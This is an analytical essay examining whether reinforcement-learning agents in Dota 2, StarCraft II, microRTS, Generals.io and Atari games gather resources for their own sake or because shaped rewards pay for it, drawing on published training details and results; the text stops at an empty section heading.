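The one-against-one agent learned creep blocking with help from human replays and a dedicated reward. In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), Greg Brockman of OpenAI recalls training a network to imitate the replays. The network copied the movement but sometimes zigzagged across the lane when there were no creeps to block. A colleague then improved it by reinforcement learning, using what OpenAI describes as a reward for creep blocking. OpenAI trained this skill separately because blocking takes place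 before the opponent appears. One later improvement to the blocking raised the whole agent's TrueSkill by one point.

Afterwards, a team member left an agent training to play a two-against-two game while he was on holiday. When he came back, it had learned to block creeps "without any special guidance or reward". The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) also reported that OpenAI's newer bots had learned the technique by themselves.

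This is good evidence that an agent can learn to seek an advantageous position because the position helps with something else. But OpenAI did not say what else the two-against-two agent was rewarded for. OpenAI's other agents were usually rewarded for gold or last hits, and if this one was too, it could have learned to block creeps because blocking brought in more of those rewards. The position would still have had instrumental value, but for earning resource rewards and not necessarily for winning.

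The one-against-one agent also learned to bait its opponents, though OpenAI researcher Szymon Sidor told Y Combinator that it had no explicit incentive to do so. It took needless damage at the start of a game, then fought back hard when the opponent came in for the kill. A semi-professional tester tried to exploit the apparent mistake and lost several games before finding a way to beat the agent. The agent was giving up health, which it was rewarded for keeping, to gain something later. Here too, that gain could have been a kill rather than the win, because its shaped reward also covered kills.

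### Later agents for similar games

Later work on Honor of Kings, the mobile game also known as King of Glory, continued to reward agents for gold. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022) presents a version of the game for research. Its reward table lists 0.006 for each unit of gold, −0.6 for killing an enemy hero and −1 for dying, the same values OpenAI Five used. It also lists 0.006 for each unit of experience, three times OpenAI Five's rate.

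An earlier Honor of Kings project did publish gold income. In *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent played one-against-one matches against five top professionals. In the match-up with the closest incomes, the agent earned 954 gold per minute to the professional's 754. In the most lopsided, it earned 853 to 431. These figures alone do not show how much of the agent's income depended on the reward, because a stronger player tends to earn more gold anyway by killing the opponent more often and keeping them away from the creeps.

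## AlphaStar: rewards for building what humans built

In StarCraft II, two players build economies to pay for the armies they fight with. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a master's thesis by one of the program's developers, explains that each player starts with one base and a dozen workers, which mine resources. The player spends these resources on more workers, buildings, fighting units, research, and new bases that open up more of the map for mining. A player who loses every building loses the game. Spending on workers brings in more resources later but leaves fewer soldiers now, so a player with a fast-growing economy can lose to an early attack, known as a rush.

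DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of human StarCraft II players, in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it played anonymously on the game's official online service and ended above 99.8% of ranked players with each of the three races (factions with different units and buildings). AlphaStar's network itself chose what to build.

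Vinyals and colleagues describe no reward for minerals or income like the one OpenAI Five received for gold. They did reward AlphaStar for building what a human player had built, which affects how its economic play should be interpreted.

### Four training signals

| Signal | What it does | Which agents had it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Gives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss | All |
| Initial imitation | Trains the network to predict human actions, before it plays for any reward | All |
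| Imitation penalty | Deducts for action probabilities that differ from the imitation network's | All |
| Pseudo-rewards | Reward the agent for following a strategy taken from a human game | Main agents only |

The reward for the game's result had no discount (γ = 1), so an eventual win counted as much for actions in the first minute as for actions in the last. DeepMind used human games to guide play in the opening, whereas OpenAI had used shaped rewards.

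In the imitation stage, the network trained on 971,000 replays (recorded games) by players in the top 22%, then on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. It had not yet received any reward, but it ranked above 84% of human players online. When both sides played Protoss, it beat the game's built-in Elite bot in 96% of games. It could also build every unit in the game. All this requires mining and spending a lot of resources, so AlphaStar had a working economy before reinforcement learning began.

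The imitation penalty then held it near that style of play. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. One common form is

KL = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

where p(a) is the imitation network's probability for action a, and q(a) is the probability under the policy in training. Suppose the imitation network, in some position, builds a worker with probability 0.8 and does something else with probability 0.2. A policy with the same probabilities has a penalty of 0. If training lowers the probability of a worker to 0.4, the penalty is 0.33, and if training raises it to 0.95, the penalty is 0.14. The agent therefore loses something by building fewer workers than people do, and also by building more.

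### The strategy statistic

Vinyals and colleagues based the pseudo-rewards on z, a summary of one human game. The first part of z, the build order, lists the first 20 buildings and units that the player built. The second part records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present at some point in the game. During training, the program drew a z at random from the human games, gave it to the agent as an input, and rewarded the agent for play that resembled it.

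A build order resembles the human's when the edit distance between them is small. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. In a shortened example, the first six things the human built were a supply depot, a barracks, a new base and three soldiers.

| Agent's first six constructions | Edit distance from the human's |
|---|---|
| Depot, barracks, base, soldier, soldier, soldier | 0 |
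| Depot, barracks, soldier, soldier, soldier, soldier | 1 |
| Depot, barracks, base, base, soldier, soldier | 1 |
| Depot, barracks, base, base, base, base | 3 |

A larger distance means a lower pseudo-reward. The agent that builds one more base than the human scores the same as the agent that builds none, and the agent that expands most scores lowest. If the human had rushed, the agent would score highest by keeping its economy small too. DeepMind used this pseudo-reward to train 17 test opponents on hand-picked strategies, including the cannon rush, in which a player secretly builds gun towers near the enemy's base.

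The other part of z uses the Hamming distance, the number of entries on which two lists of equal length disagree. Suppose the human's game contained soldiers and tanks but no aircraft and no armour upgrade. An agent that builds all four has a distance of 2. An agent with ten soldiers and one tank has a distance of 0, as does one with a hundred soldiers and twenty tanks. Building more of the same unit earns nothing extra, and unspent minerals do not affect the distance.

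Liu's critique, *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (2021), describes this second part as unit counts. If that is right, building a hundred soldiers would also lower the pseudo-reward whenever the human had built fewer. Under either description, the agent does not earn more by accumulating more than the human did.

Vinyals and colleagues do not say whether workers count as units in z. This matters mostly for the build order, because players build many workers early on. If workers count, the agent gained reward by matching the human's early worker production and lost reward by exceeding it. Workers could hardly affect the second part of z, since every player starts with a dozen and the entry for workers would always match.

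It is less clear when the program compared the agent's build order with the human's, and the timing affects whether the pseudo-reward encouraged growth. According to Liu, the program ran the human replay alongside the agent's game and compared the two after the same number of steps. An agent with eight constructions when the human had six would then be at least two edits away, and would lose reward for growing too fast. Liu's analysis draws on a small reproduction of the program, presented in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (2021). In *TStarBot-X* (2020), Han, Xiong and colleagues, who copied AlphaStar's reward for a StarCraft agent at Tencent, describe comparing the agent's build order so far with the one stored in z. If the stored order is the full list of 20, each correct construction brings the agent closer to it. The pseudo-reward would then be a small resource payment, because the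 agent would earn reward for building a new base on the list. Unlike OpenAI Five's payment for gold, it would stop at the end of the list.

Each type of pseudo-reward was active only 25% of the time. If the program chose separately at random for each of two types, one for each part of z, neither was active 56% of the time. With four types, as in Han and colleagues' version, none was active 32% of the time. The main agents therefore did much of their training with only the result and the imitation penalty to guide them.

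AlphaStar also had a separate value function, or forecast of future reward, for each type of reward. This kept its estimate of its chance of winning from getting mixed up with its estimate of how closely it would resemble the human. Both still influenced the policy, because training combined them in a weighted sum. In the online games against people, DeepMind used the policy without a z to follow, so the agent could choose its own strategy.

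### What each use of human data added

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of the human data in a simplified setting with one map, only Protoss-against-Protoss games, and no exploiters (agents trained to find weaknesses in the others). Each run lasted at most 10 billion steps, which would take a little over two days at the speed they give for the full system. The final agents trained for 44 days. The ratings are in Elo points, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0.

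| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Trained without human data | 149 |
| Built-in Very Easy bot | 418 |
| Built-in Elite bot | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same with the imitation penalty | 1,400 |
| The same with the penalty and z | 1,540 |

Vinyals and colleagues estimate that, on this scale, a player who leads by d points wins a share Φ(d/400) of games, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The step from 1,400 to 1,540 therefore corresponds to winning about 64% of games against the version without z. Adding the imitation penalty made a bigger difference, equivalent to winning about 83% of games against the version without it. The formula is only a rough guide. By its estimate, the imitation agent should beat the Elite bot in 80% of games, but the measured rates were 87% before the extra training on strong players and 96% after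 it.

The agent at 1,020 is the most informative here because it began with human skill and then trained only on game results, with no penalty for departing from human play and no z to follow. If mining had been useless for winning, this agent could have stopped doing it. By the formula, it would still beat the Elite bot in about 85% of games, which would be hard without some economy.

But Vinyals and colleagues published no count of the agent's workers, bases or income. It may have kept the human economy because that helped it win, or only because two days of training were too short to change the habit. Or it may have shifted towards rushes, which need less mining. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation in this run, so the reward for winning had not improved the agent's play very much.

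### Why the run without human data reveals little

The agent trained without human data was rewarded only for the result of the game, but it seems too weak to be a good test of whether an agent gathers resources without being rewarded for it. It reached 149 points. By the same formula, the Very Easy bot would beat it in about three games out of four, and it would beat a bot that never acts in only about 65% of games. An agent that could reliably send a few soldiers to an undefended base would beat that inactive bot nearly every time.

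If this agent mined very little, it may simply have been because it could not play. Minerals help a player only if the player turns them into soldiers who then fight competently. An agent that has not learned these later steps gains nothing from mining, so a reward for winning gives it no reason to mine more. The instrumental value of a resource depends on the agent's skill, and for an agent at 149 points it may have been close to zero.

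Choi's example of such a long chain is harassing an opponent with Banshees, aircraft that can turn invisible. The player has to scout the enemy's defences, put up several buildings in order, produce the aircraft, research invisibility and then fly the attack well. Choi points out that carrying out the plan with any part missing is worse than not trying it. With about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, an agent exploring at random almost never completes such a sequence and so never learns that it is worthwhile.

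An agent can fail to gather resources even when gathering is its whole task. Liu trained agents to build the strongest economy they could in the opening minutes. Agents that chose units from a list, as AlphaStar did, learned the task faster. Agents that had to select things by their position on the screen, as a person does with a mouse, had a flat learning curve. Both groups had the same goal, so the difference in their economies came from how hard the actions were to learn.

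OpenAI's agent for five-on-five Dota 2, rewarded only for winning, got much further. But a script bought its items, so it didn't have to discover one of the steps that a StarCraft agent does.

### Rewards for particular units in January 2019

An earlier version of AlphaStar had a reward closer to a resource payment. In December 2018 it beat two professional players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement published the next month, explains that this version came from a league, a growing population of agents that trained against one another for 14 days. DeepMind gave each agent its own objective to keep the league varied. Some had to beat one particular rival, while another might have to beat many rivals "by building more of a particular game unit".

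An agent with that objective had a reason to build the unit beyond its use in battle. It also had an indirect reason to mine, since building units uses resources, although it could instead have built fewer of the other units. DeepMind did not publish which units earned the reward, how large it was, or whether the agents that beat TLO and MaNa had it. Vinyals and colleagues mention no such reward for the later version, which used z for the same purpose, to keep strategies varied.

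A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* took the rewards as a sign that the program could not explore the game's strategies on its own. Vinyals and colleagues agree, at least about simple methods. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, so ordinary training steers it away from aircraft before it can learn to use them.

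The January announcement also contains the best hint that AlphaStar gathered resources because doing so won games. Early in training, agents in the league favoured quick, risky attacks. They later dropped these for other strategies, and one of DeepMind's examples is over-extending a base with more workers to gain economic strength. Imitation explains this less well than it explains ordinary mining, because the league started from human play and arrived at the strategy after days of competition. Once the agents could survive a rush, extra workers had time to gather more minerals than had been spent on them.

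Still, this is a single remark, and DeepMind gave no worker counts and did not say which objectives those agents had. The later paper does not resolve this either, because its chart of the units that agents built during training omits workers for clarity.

Liu looked at 90 replays of the final version. Playing as Zerg, AlphaStar took a second base and then attacked with one kind of unit, the Ravager, in 93.3% of games. When an opponent destroyed its second base early, it tried to build a new one far away, where its workers were easy to attack. This may have been a learned habit that was no longer useful. But a player who has lost a base does need another source of income, so the agent's mistake may have been only the location. Liu thinks it had no alternative plan. In another game, enemy units that it could not see attacked its army for minutes, and it never built the detector that would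 have revealed them, although it had met the requirements for building one.

### Later agents with less computing power or less human data

Liu objects that z encourages an agent to imitate people when it could be exploring new tactics. But developers who tried to match AlphaStar with fewer computers added more human knowledge. Han and colleagues trained TStarBot-X to play Zerg against Zerg, starting from 309,571 human replays. Their system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. They first copied AlphaStar's league as closely as they could. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league built only a few types of unit.

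An early attack means fighting before a large economy can help. These agents had learned human economic play, had an undiscounted reward for winning and were still penalised for departing from imitation, yet training moved them towards strategies that need less gathering. A reward for winning therefore encourages gathering only when it helps beat the current opponents, and a bigger economy is a waste of time if those opponents can't stop a rush. Han and colleagues suspect that their agents explored too little. If so, a longer run might have got past the rushes, as DeepMind's league did.

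To fix this, they trained several specialist opponents on human games that featured particular units or strategies. They also wrote rules for a few critical situations, such as which unit to build against another, and trained the main agent to follow them. After 57 days, the agent won 35 of its 36 games against four expert players, two of them Grandmasters. Its success is little evidence of whether agents will gather resources without being rewarded for it, since people had supplied even more of its strategy than of AlphaStar's.

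*Two-Bridge* (2026), a set of StarCraft II tests of movement and combat, reports results for agents trained without human data for 10 million steps on ordinary computers. Their win rates stayed low in both the basic version and the one that placed combat nearby. They learned more clearly when their destination was close. These runs were a thousandth of the length of DeepMind's ablations, so they mainly confirm how slowly such agents learn.

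Agents can learn to play some strategy games well without human data. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that learned Generals.io, a simpler game than StarCraft II, with only a win-or-loss reward and no human games. After training for seven days on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. AlphaStar's rating of 149 therefore reflects the difficulty of StarCraft II and the short training run, and does not show that learning from wins alone fails in general.

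By September 2026 there was another way to play StarCraft II without replays. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of the game, its raw interface and an empty file, and had them write a program that plays by itself. The agents could test their programs as often as they liked. Three programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the hardest built-in opponent, which cheats, on new maps and starting conditions. Programs by Anthropic's Fable 5 won no games at that level, though their win rate averaged 59% against the Elite bot.

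A language model wrote the rules for these programs, which were not trained by reinforcement learning, rewarded for minerals, or taught to imitate recorded games. The model was presumably trained on a great deal of human writing about strategy games, so a rule to mine heavily may come from a strategy guide rather than an independent discovery that mining helps. Huang and Xiao report wins but not resource income, so the size of these programs' economies is unknown.

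They do describe one case in which a coding agent worked out for itself why it needed a resource. It was writing a program to play Civilization, an empire-building game, and its settlers, the units that found new cities, kept vanishing soon after they were built. The agent attributed this to enemy attacks and twice added escorts, which did not help. It then learned from the game's log that the settlers were disbanding for lack of food. It changed the program to build settlers only when there was a food surplus, replayed the same game and saw a new settler survive. Nobody had rewarded the agent for food. It secured food to support the settlers it was using to try to win, although the finished program won only 2 of its 16 test games.

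## Strategy-game experiments that switch resource payments on and off

In 2017, DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, released a version of StarCraft II for research on learning agents. It offered two rewards. One depended only on the result, giving 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The other was based on the Blizzard score, which players normally see only when a game ends. The paper *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) reports training the same network designs with each reward, so one can compare how the agents behaved with and without a reward for mining.

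### The Blizzard score

The score adds up a player's unspent resources, upgrades, units and buildings, including anything still under construction. At each step the agent's reward was the change in this total. Spending leaves the score unchanged, because the minerals turn into something of equal value. An imaginary game shows how the rewards add up:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Workers mine 1,000 minerals | +1,000 |
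| The agent spends 400 of them on soldiers | 0 |
| The soldiers destroy enemy buildings worth 600 | 0 |
| The soldiers die | −400 |
| Total | +600 |

Like potential-based shaping, this reward deducts for losses. But the agent keeps the reward for whatever it still owns at the end, and it gets nothing for winning. Attacking can only reduce its reward, unless the attack prevents later damage to its own side. A quick victory would also end its income from mining.

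The agents played against the easiest of the game's ten built-in opponents, and games that reached 30 minutes counted as ties. Vinyals and colleagues tried three network designs and ran 100 experiments per method, each lasting 600 million steps. No agent learned to win a single game with either reward.

Most of the agents trained on the score learned to leave their starting workers mining and built no further units or structures. None of the win-only agents found a workable strategy. The most successful one avoided constant defeat by flying its buildings out of reach, a special ability of its race, the Terrans. The weak opponent struggled to destroy them within the half-hour limit, so the agent got a tie worth 0 instead of a loss worth −1.

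Although the score rewarded mining, the agents trained on it had learned very little about gathering. Workers in StarCraft II keep mining until they get another order, so the agents only had to leave them alone. The agents also collected much less than they could have. Building a worker doesn't lower the score and brings in more minerals, yet most agents never built one.

A smaller test rewarded agents only for the resources they collected in a limited time. The payments again led agents to protect their starting income, but they rarely learned to increase it. According to Vinyals and colleagues, only the best agent with a convolutional design learned to do so by building more workers. It averaged 3,978 points, against 6,880 for a DeepMind game tester and 7,566 for a Grandmaster.

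Nobody reported how much the win-only agents mined. A Terran base can't take in minerals while it is in the air, so the agent that flew its buildings away may have given up all its income. That would make sense for an agent that couldn't turn minerals into a useful army. The experiment also changed more than the payment for resources, since the score-trained agents had no reward for winning.

### Passing up the chance to attack

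These failures reflect the methods of 2017. *TStarBots* (2018) presented two agents that could beat all ten built-in opponents, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other following hand-written rules. In *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018) also trained agents that won full games, and they compared three rewards.

Macro-actions, which are short sequences of commands taken from expert players' games, made the game easier for the agent to learn. One macro-action might select a worker, order a building and send the worker back to the minerals. Every eight seconds a controller network chose between a network that ran the base and a policy that ran the army. The agent could use only two kinds of soldier and never opened a second base.

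The three rewards were the result of the game, the Blizzard score, and a handcrafted mixture. The best version of the mixture combined the result, a penalty for taking too long, and rewards based on the number of workers, buildings and soldiers.

Pang and colleagues found that a higher Blizzard score did not always go with more wins, especially against easy opponents. An agent trying to raise its score could ignore an opening to attack the enemy base and lose its best chance of winning. Their example is training against level 2, the second-easiest opponent. The reward explains this behavior well, since the score rewards building up and never attacking. Pang and colleagues don't say how often the agent ignored such openings, or how many minerals it had collected by then.

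The agent trained with the win-only reward did about as well at low difficulty as the one trained with the handcrafted reward. It did relatively poorly against level 7, the hardest opponent that doesn't cheat. Its success against easy opponents is some evidence that an agent will use resources without being rewarded for them, because it had to turn minerals into soldiers and destroy the enemy's buildings to win. But its starting workers supplied some minerals anyway, and Pang and colleagues do not report whether it built more workers.

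Pang and colleagues describe how their trained agents usually played. The agents first produced workers until they had nearly enough to use all the minerals, then switched to soldiers, and attacked once the army was large enough. Pang and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with discovering this order. But if these agents were trained with the handcrafted reward, they were rewarded for workers, which could explain the first stage even if they weren't planning ahead for the battle.

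### What winning is worth in microRTS

MicroRTS is a much smaller strategy game than StarCraft, made for research. Players move units around a grid, harvest resources, carry them back to a base and spend them on workers, buildings and combat units. A worker needs a new order for every move and every harvest, so an agent can't do what the StarCraft agents did and keep an economy going by doing nothing.

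By default, the game rewards the agent only for winning. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) notes that designers often have to add shaped rewards to get learning started. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) chose their shaped rewards by hand, with very little tuning. The table applies the weights of those rewards to two invented games. In one, the agent wins early by attacking with its workers. In the other, it harvests for a long time, builds a small army and loses.

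| Event | Reward for each | Quick winner | Harvesting loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting a resource | +1 | 5 times: 5 | 30 times: 30 |
| Producing a worker | +1 | 4 times: 4 | 4 times: 4 |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 | None: 0 | Once: 0.2 |
| Producing a combat unit | +4 | None: 0 | 4 times: 16 |
| Making a valid attack | +1 | 8 times: 8 | 4 times: 4 |
| Result | +10 or −10 | +10 | −10 |
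| Total | | 27 | 44.2 |

The losing agent scores well above the winner, and would still score 28 without its barracks and soldiers. Winning earns 20 more points than losing, a difference that a losing agent can make up by harvesting 20 more resources or producing five more combat units.

Discounting further favors harvesting over winning. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Huang and colleagues used, a win 500 steps away is worth 0.07, while a resource harvested now is worth 1. An agent still has no reason to lose on purpose. If it is strong enough, it does better to harvest first and win later, so these weights are more likely to delay a victory than to prevent one.

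Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn more from other rewarded behaviour than from winning. They avoided a larger reward for winning because, in their experience, very large rewards can make learning worse. When they repeated a training run from different random starting points, the agents consistently learned to collect the shaped rewards, earning similar amounts, but their win records could differ drastically.

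A comparison of two ways of giving orders supports the same conclusion. One method chose orders for units one at a time, and the other, called Gridnet, chose them for the whole map at once. Gridnet agents earned far more shaped reward but had similar game results. They built more barracks and combat units and harvested more effectively by using three workers, a technique Huang and colleagues had not seen in any existing program.

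Harvesting that adds reward without adding wins may well be more than the agents need. But both groups got the same rewards for resources, so comparing them can't show how much they would have harvested without those rewards. Rewarding resources also did not rule out fast attacks. The best agent, which won 91% of its games against 13 other programs, usually harvested with two workers and destroyed the enemy base with an early worker attack.

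### Learning from a paid partner

In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) looked for a way to train an agent rewarded only for winning, without waiting for it to get its first win by chance. They trained two networks together. The auxiliary agent learned from a shaped reward that included payments for resources, while the main agent learned only from the sparse reward for the task's actual goal.

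At the start, the auxiliary agent chose 95% of the actions, and the main agent chose the rest. Both networks learned from the same games, each using its own reward. Since most actions came from the other network, the program had to adjust how much the main agent learned from each one. It multiplied the action's effect by the ratio

ρ = π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network being trained would choose action a in situation s, and π_b(a | s) is the probability under the network that chose it. Suppose the auxiliary agent harvests with probability 0.5 where the main agent would do so with probability 0.1. A harvest that turns out well then counts a fifth as much in the main agent's training as it otherwise would. The program also limited the effect of large ratios, so that no action could change a network too much.

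In the short version of the method, the auxiliary agent chose 95% of actions for the first 800,000 steps, and its share then fell steadily to zero over the next million. In the long version, these periods lasted 2 million and 7 million steps. In a mixed version, its share stopped falling at 50%, so both networks kept choosing actions. Some runs also skipped any batch of games in which a network had earned no reward, because too many such batches seemed to make the main agent settle on a useless policy.

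This resembles paying an agent for resources and then stopping the payments partway through training. The main agent sees successful harvesting early on, but only ever learns from the goal.

Huang and Ontañón tested the method on three tasks:

| Task | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to attack | +1 per valid attack | The same, plus a reward for moving closer to the enemy base |
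| Produce combat units | +1 per combat unit | +7 per combat unit, +1 per building, +1 for harvesting a resource and +1 for returning it |
| Defeat a mostly random enemy | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | +5 for a win, +7 per combat unit, +1 each for harvests, returns, workers and attacks, +0.2 per building, and a reward for approaching the enemy |

The next table gives the average and spread of results over ten runs. All figures use the sparse reward, so they measure success at the task and exclude the payments.

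| Training | Attacks | Combat units | Result against random enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 3.30 ± 5.04 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Shaped reward only | 10.00 ± 0.00 | 9.57 ± 0.30 | 0.08 ± 0.17 |
| Short guidance, skipping unrewarded batches | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 9.48 ± 0.51 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Long guidance, skipping unrewarded batches | 11.00 ± 0.01 | 6.96 ± 4.04 | 0.52 ± 0.35 |
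| Mixed guidance | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 9.67 ± 0.17 | 0.40 ± 0.37 |

The task of producing combat units reveals the most about gathering, because an agent has to harvest resources and build a barracks before it can produce a unit. Agents with only the sparse reward almost never got that far, so they never learned to use resources to produce units.

Agents with the shaped reward learned, but they harvested every available resource before they began to produce combat units. Huang and Ontañón think the rewards for harvesting were so easy to get that the agents exhausted them before looking for others. After short guidance, agents harvested and produced units at the same time. In the games chosen to illustrate this, the guided agent had three combat units by step 890, and the shaped agent had three by step 1,410.

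The two kinds of agent produced almost the same number of units, 9.48 and 9.57. The harvesting reward mostly changed the order of play, making agents put harvesting first for longer than the task required, which would be dangerous against an enemy that attacked early. The guided agents still harvested without any reward for it, because they needed the resources to make units. This is good evidence that harvesting had instrumental value, although the guided agents first met it in games played by an agent that was rewarded for it.

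Long guidance had a different effect. Those agents also harvested everything before making units, even though they had never been rewarded for harvesting, were choosing all their own actions by the end, and had a reason to produce units sooner because of discounting. They had evidently picked up the habit from their long exposure to a partner that was rewarded for harvesting.

Against the mostly random enemy, some agents with the shaped reward attacked early with their workers, while others focused on harvesting and producing units. Huang and Ontañón show one that had built workers, barracks and soldiers but had not won by step 6,000. After long guidance, agents that skipped unrewarded batches almost always attacked with their workers, and the one shown was about to win at step 440. Their average result was 0.52, compared with 0.08 for the shaped agents.

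Here the agents that learned from the result alone apparently built up less and won more, as one would expect if rewarding harvesting had caused surplus gathering. But Huang and Ontañón did not count harvested resources, and the shaped reward also rewarded attacks and combat units, so the harvesting reward may not fully explain the difference. The enemy was also very weak, so a strong economy was of little use. The method was fragile, since short guidance did no better on this task than the sparse reward alone.

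### Phasing out the payments

Later microRTS agents faced better opponents. RAISocketAI won the game's 2023 competition, the first agent trained by deep reinforcement learning to do so. Goodfriend (2024), in *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS*, describes how its training moved from shaped rewards to the result of the game. The program kept separate forecasts for three rewards and changed their weights over time. For the networks that played on larger maps, the schedule was:

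| Stage | Steps | Shaped reward | Win or loss | Lead in the cost of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 million | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Transition | 60 million | Falling | Rising | Falling |
| End | 40 million | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

*Transformers as Policies for Variable Action Environments* (2023) describes a microRTS agent trained with shaped rewards modelled closely on those in Gym-μRTS. Harvesting earned a reward for most of the training but nothing in the last fifth.

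Goodfriend gives win rates but no count of resources harvested, so it is unclear whether the agents harvested less once the payments stopped. They still played well. On the smaller maps, the agent at first won only 20% of games against CoacAI, the 2020 competition winner. After further training, in which it was rewarded mainly for wins and losses, it won about 90% of games against both CoacAI and Mayari, the 2021 winner. But it had also started practising against those two programs, so the change of reward may not explain the improvement.

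An agent can also win that often without a large economy. Goodfriend says that sending combat units and spare workers to attack as soon as possible is a strong strategy on every competition map except the largest. On that map, building up forces before attacking seems to work better, and the agents struggled to learn this. RAISocketAI won 98% of its games there against a simple program that attacks with workers, but lost every game against three stronger programs. Goodfriend's results don't show whether paying for harvesting early in training failed to teach it a slower strategy that depended on resources, or whether it learned one and lost it when the payments stopped.

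Goodfriend sometimes brought the payments back when adapting a trained network to a new map. He started with rewards for wins and losses, raised the weight of the shaped reward from zero to 0.4, and then lowered it back to zero. On a map with distant resources, the win rate rose from below 10% to 94%. A different network, trained further on the same map with almost all the weight on wins and losses, reached 61% in the same benchmark. That network had a faster design for larger maps and a different training history, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the payments.

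In follow-up work, Goodfriend removed the resource rewards entirely. New networks first learned to imitate Mayari and then trained only on wins and losses. Their overall win rate rose from 71% to 88%, the same as RAISocketAI's. This is evidence that an agent can play well without ever being rewarded for resources. It isn't evidence that an agent would discover harvesting by itself, because the networks had already seen how to harvest in Mayari's games.

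On the largest map, win-only training made these agents worse against the best opponents. Their win rate fell from 40% to 5% against Mayari and from 20% to zero against CoacAI, but rose from 63% to 88% against a program that rushes with light soldiers. A short horizon was not the cause, because games on this map lasted about 3,500 steps and, with Goodfriend's discount factor, a win at the end kept about 55% of its weight at the beginning. The agents may have given up some of Mayari's build-up to attack earlier, but this is a guess without figures for harvesting.

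### Payments that an agent has to give back

All these microRTS payments were ones the agent could keep. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, used potential-based shaping instead, in the strategy game Generals.io. Players there capture squares of land, which regularly produce new soldiers, and win by taking the opponent's base. They can also spend 40 to 50 soldiers to capture a castle, which then produces one soldier per turn. The potential was

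Φ = 0.3 Φ_land + 0.3 Φ_army + 0.4 Φ_castle

where each part depends on the logarithm of the agent's holdings divided by the enemy's. An agent earns reward by going from equal land to twice as much as its enemy, and loses the same amount, apart from discounting, if it falls back to equality.

Straka and Schmid first trained a network to imitate 16,320 games involving highly rated human players, then improved it through self-play with and without reward shaping. The agent rewarded only for winning soon spent most of its time massing its army and attacking, but experienced players could fend off these attacks. The agent trained with shaping built up a material advantage and took fewer risks. It won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the agent trained without shaping.

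Straka and Schmid do not say whether they set the potential to zero at the end of each game. If they did, the shaping left the best policy unchanged, and the win-only agent would have won more often by collecting more land and castles. It still massed soldiers without being rewarded for it, but it neglected these slower investments. The results of *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* suggest that more training might have corrected this.

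## Atari agents: game scores that pay for collecting

Researchers who trained agents for strategy games had to write their own resource payments. The Atari 2600, a home console that came out in 1977, spared them the trouble, because most of its games keep a score. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, presented software that runs the original games and turns each one into a reinforcement learning problem. It tracks the score and detects the end of the game. At each step, the reward is usually the change in the score:

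r_t = score_t − score_(t−1)

Over a whole game, these changes in score add up to the points the agent has gained. The agent is therefore rewarded for whatever the game's designers chose to award points for, decades earlier and with human players in mind.

Many Atari games give points for picking things up. Ms. Pac-Man eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase her, and a special pellet lets her briefly eat the ghosts too. In Montezuma's Revenge the player looks for keys and jewels, and in Pitfall! the player looks for treasure. Other games have nothing to collect. In Pong, a version of table tennis, a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, and the first to 21 wins. In Boxing, players score by landing punches.

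| Game | Event | Points | Reward after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Eating a pellet | 10 | +1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Eating a ghost | Up to 1,600 | +1 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Taking a key | 100 | +1 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Opening a door | 300 | +1 |
| Pong | The opponent misses | 1 | +1 |
| Pong | The agent misses | −1 | −1 |

Ms. Pac-Man has no final victory that eating pellets could help an agent reach. A player who clears a maze gets another one, and the game continues until the player runs out of lives. Pellets have some instrumental value, since clearing a maze gives access to more points, but an agent that eats them is mainly doing what its reward specifies. Its pellet-eating is therefore not evidence that agents seek resources whatever their goal.

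An agent rewarded for collecting still needs to look some way ahead to collect well. In Seaquest, a submarine has to pick up a swimmer and return to the surface before its air runs out. Bellemare and colleagues tested a search program that tried out possible moves in a copy of the game but could look only about a third of a second ahead. It averaged 288 points, while a program that searched deeper along the promising moves averaged 5,132.

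### How clipping changed the payments

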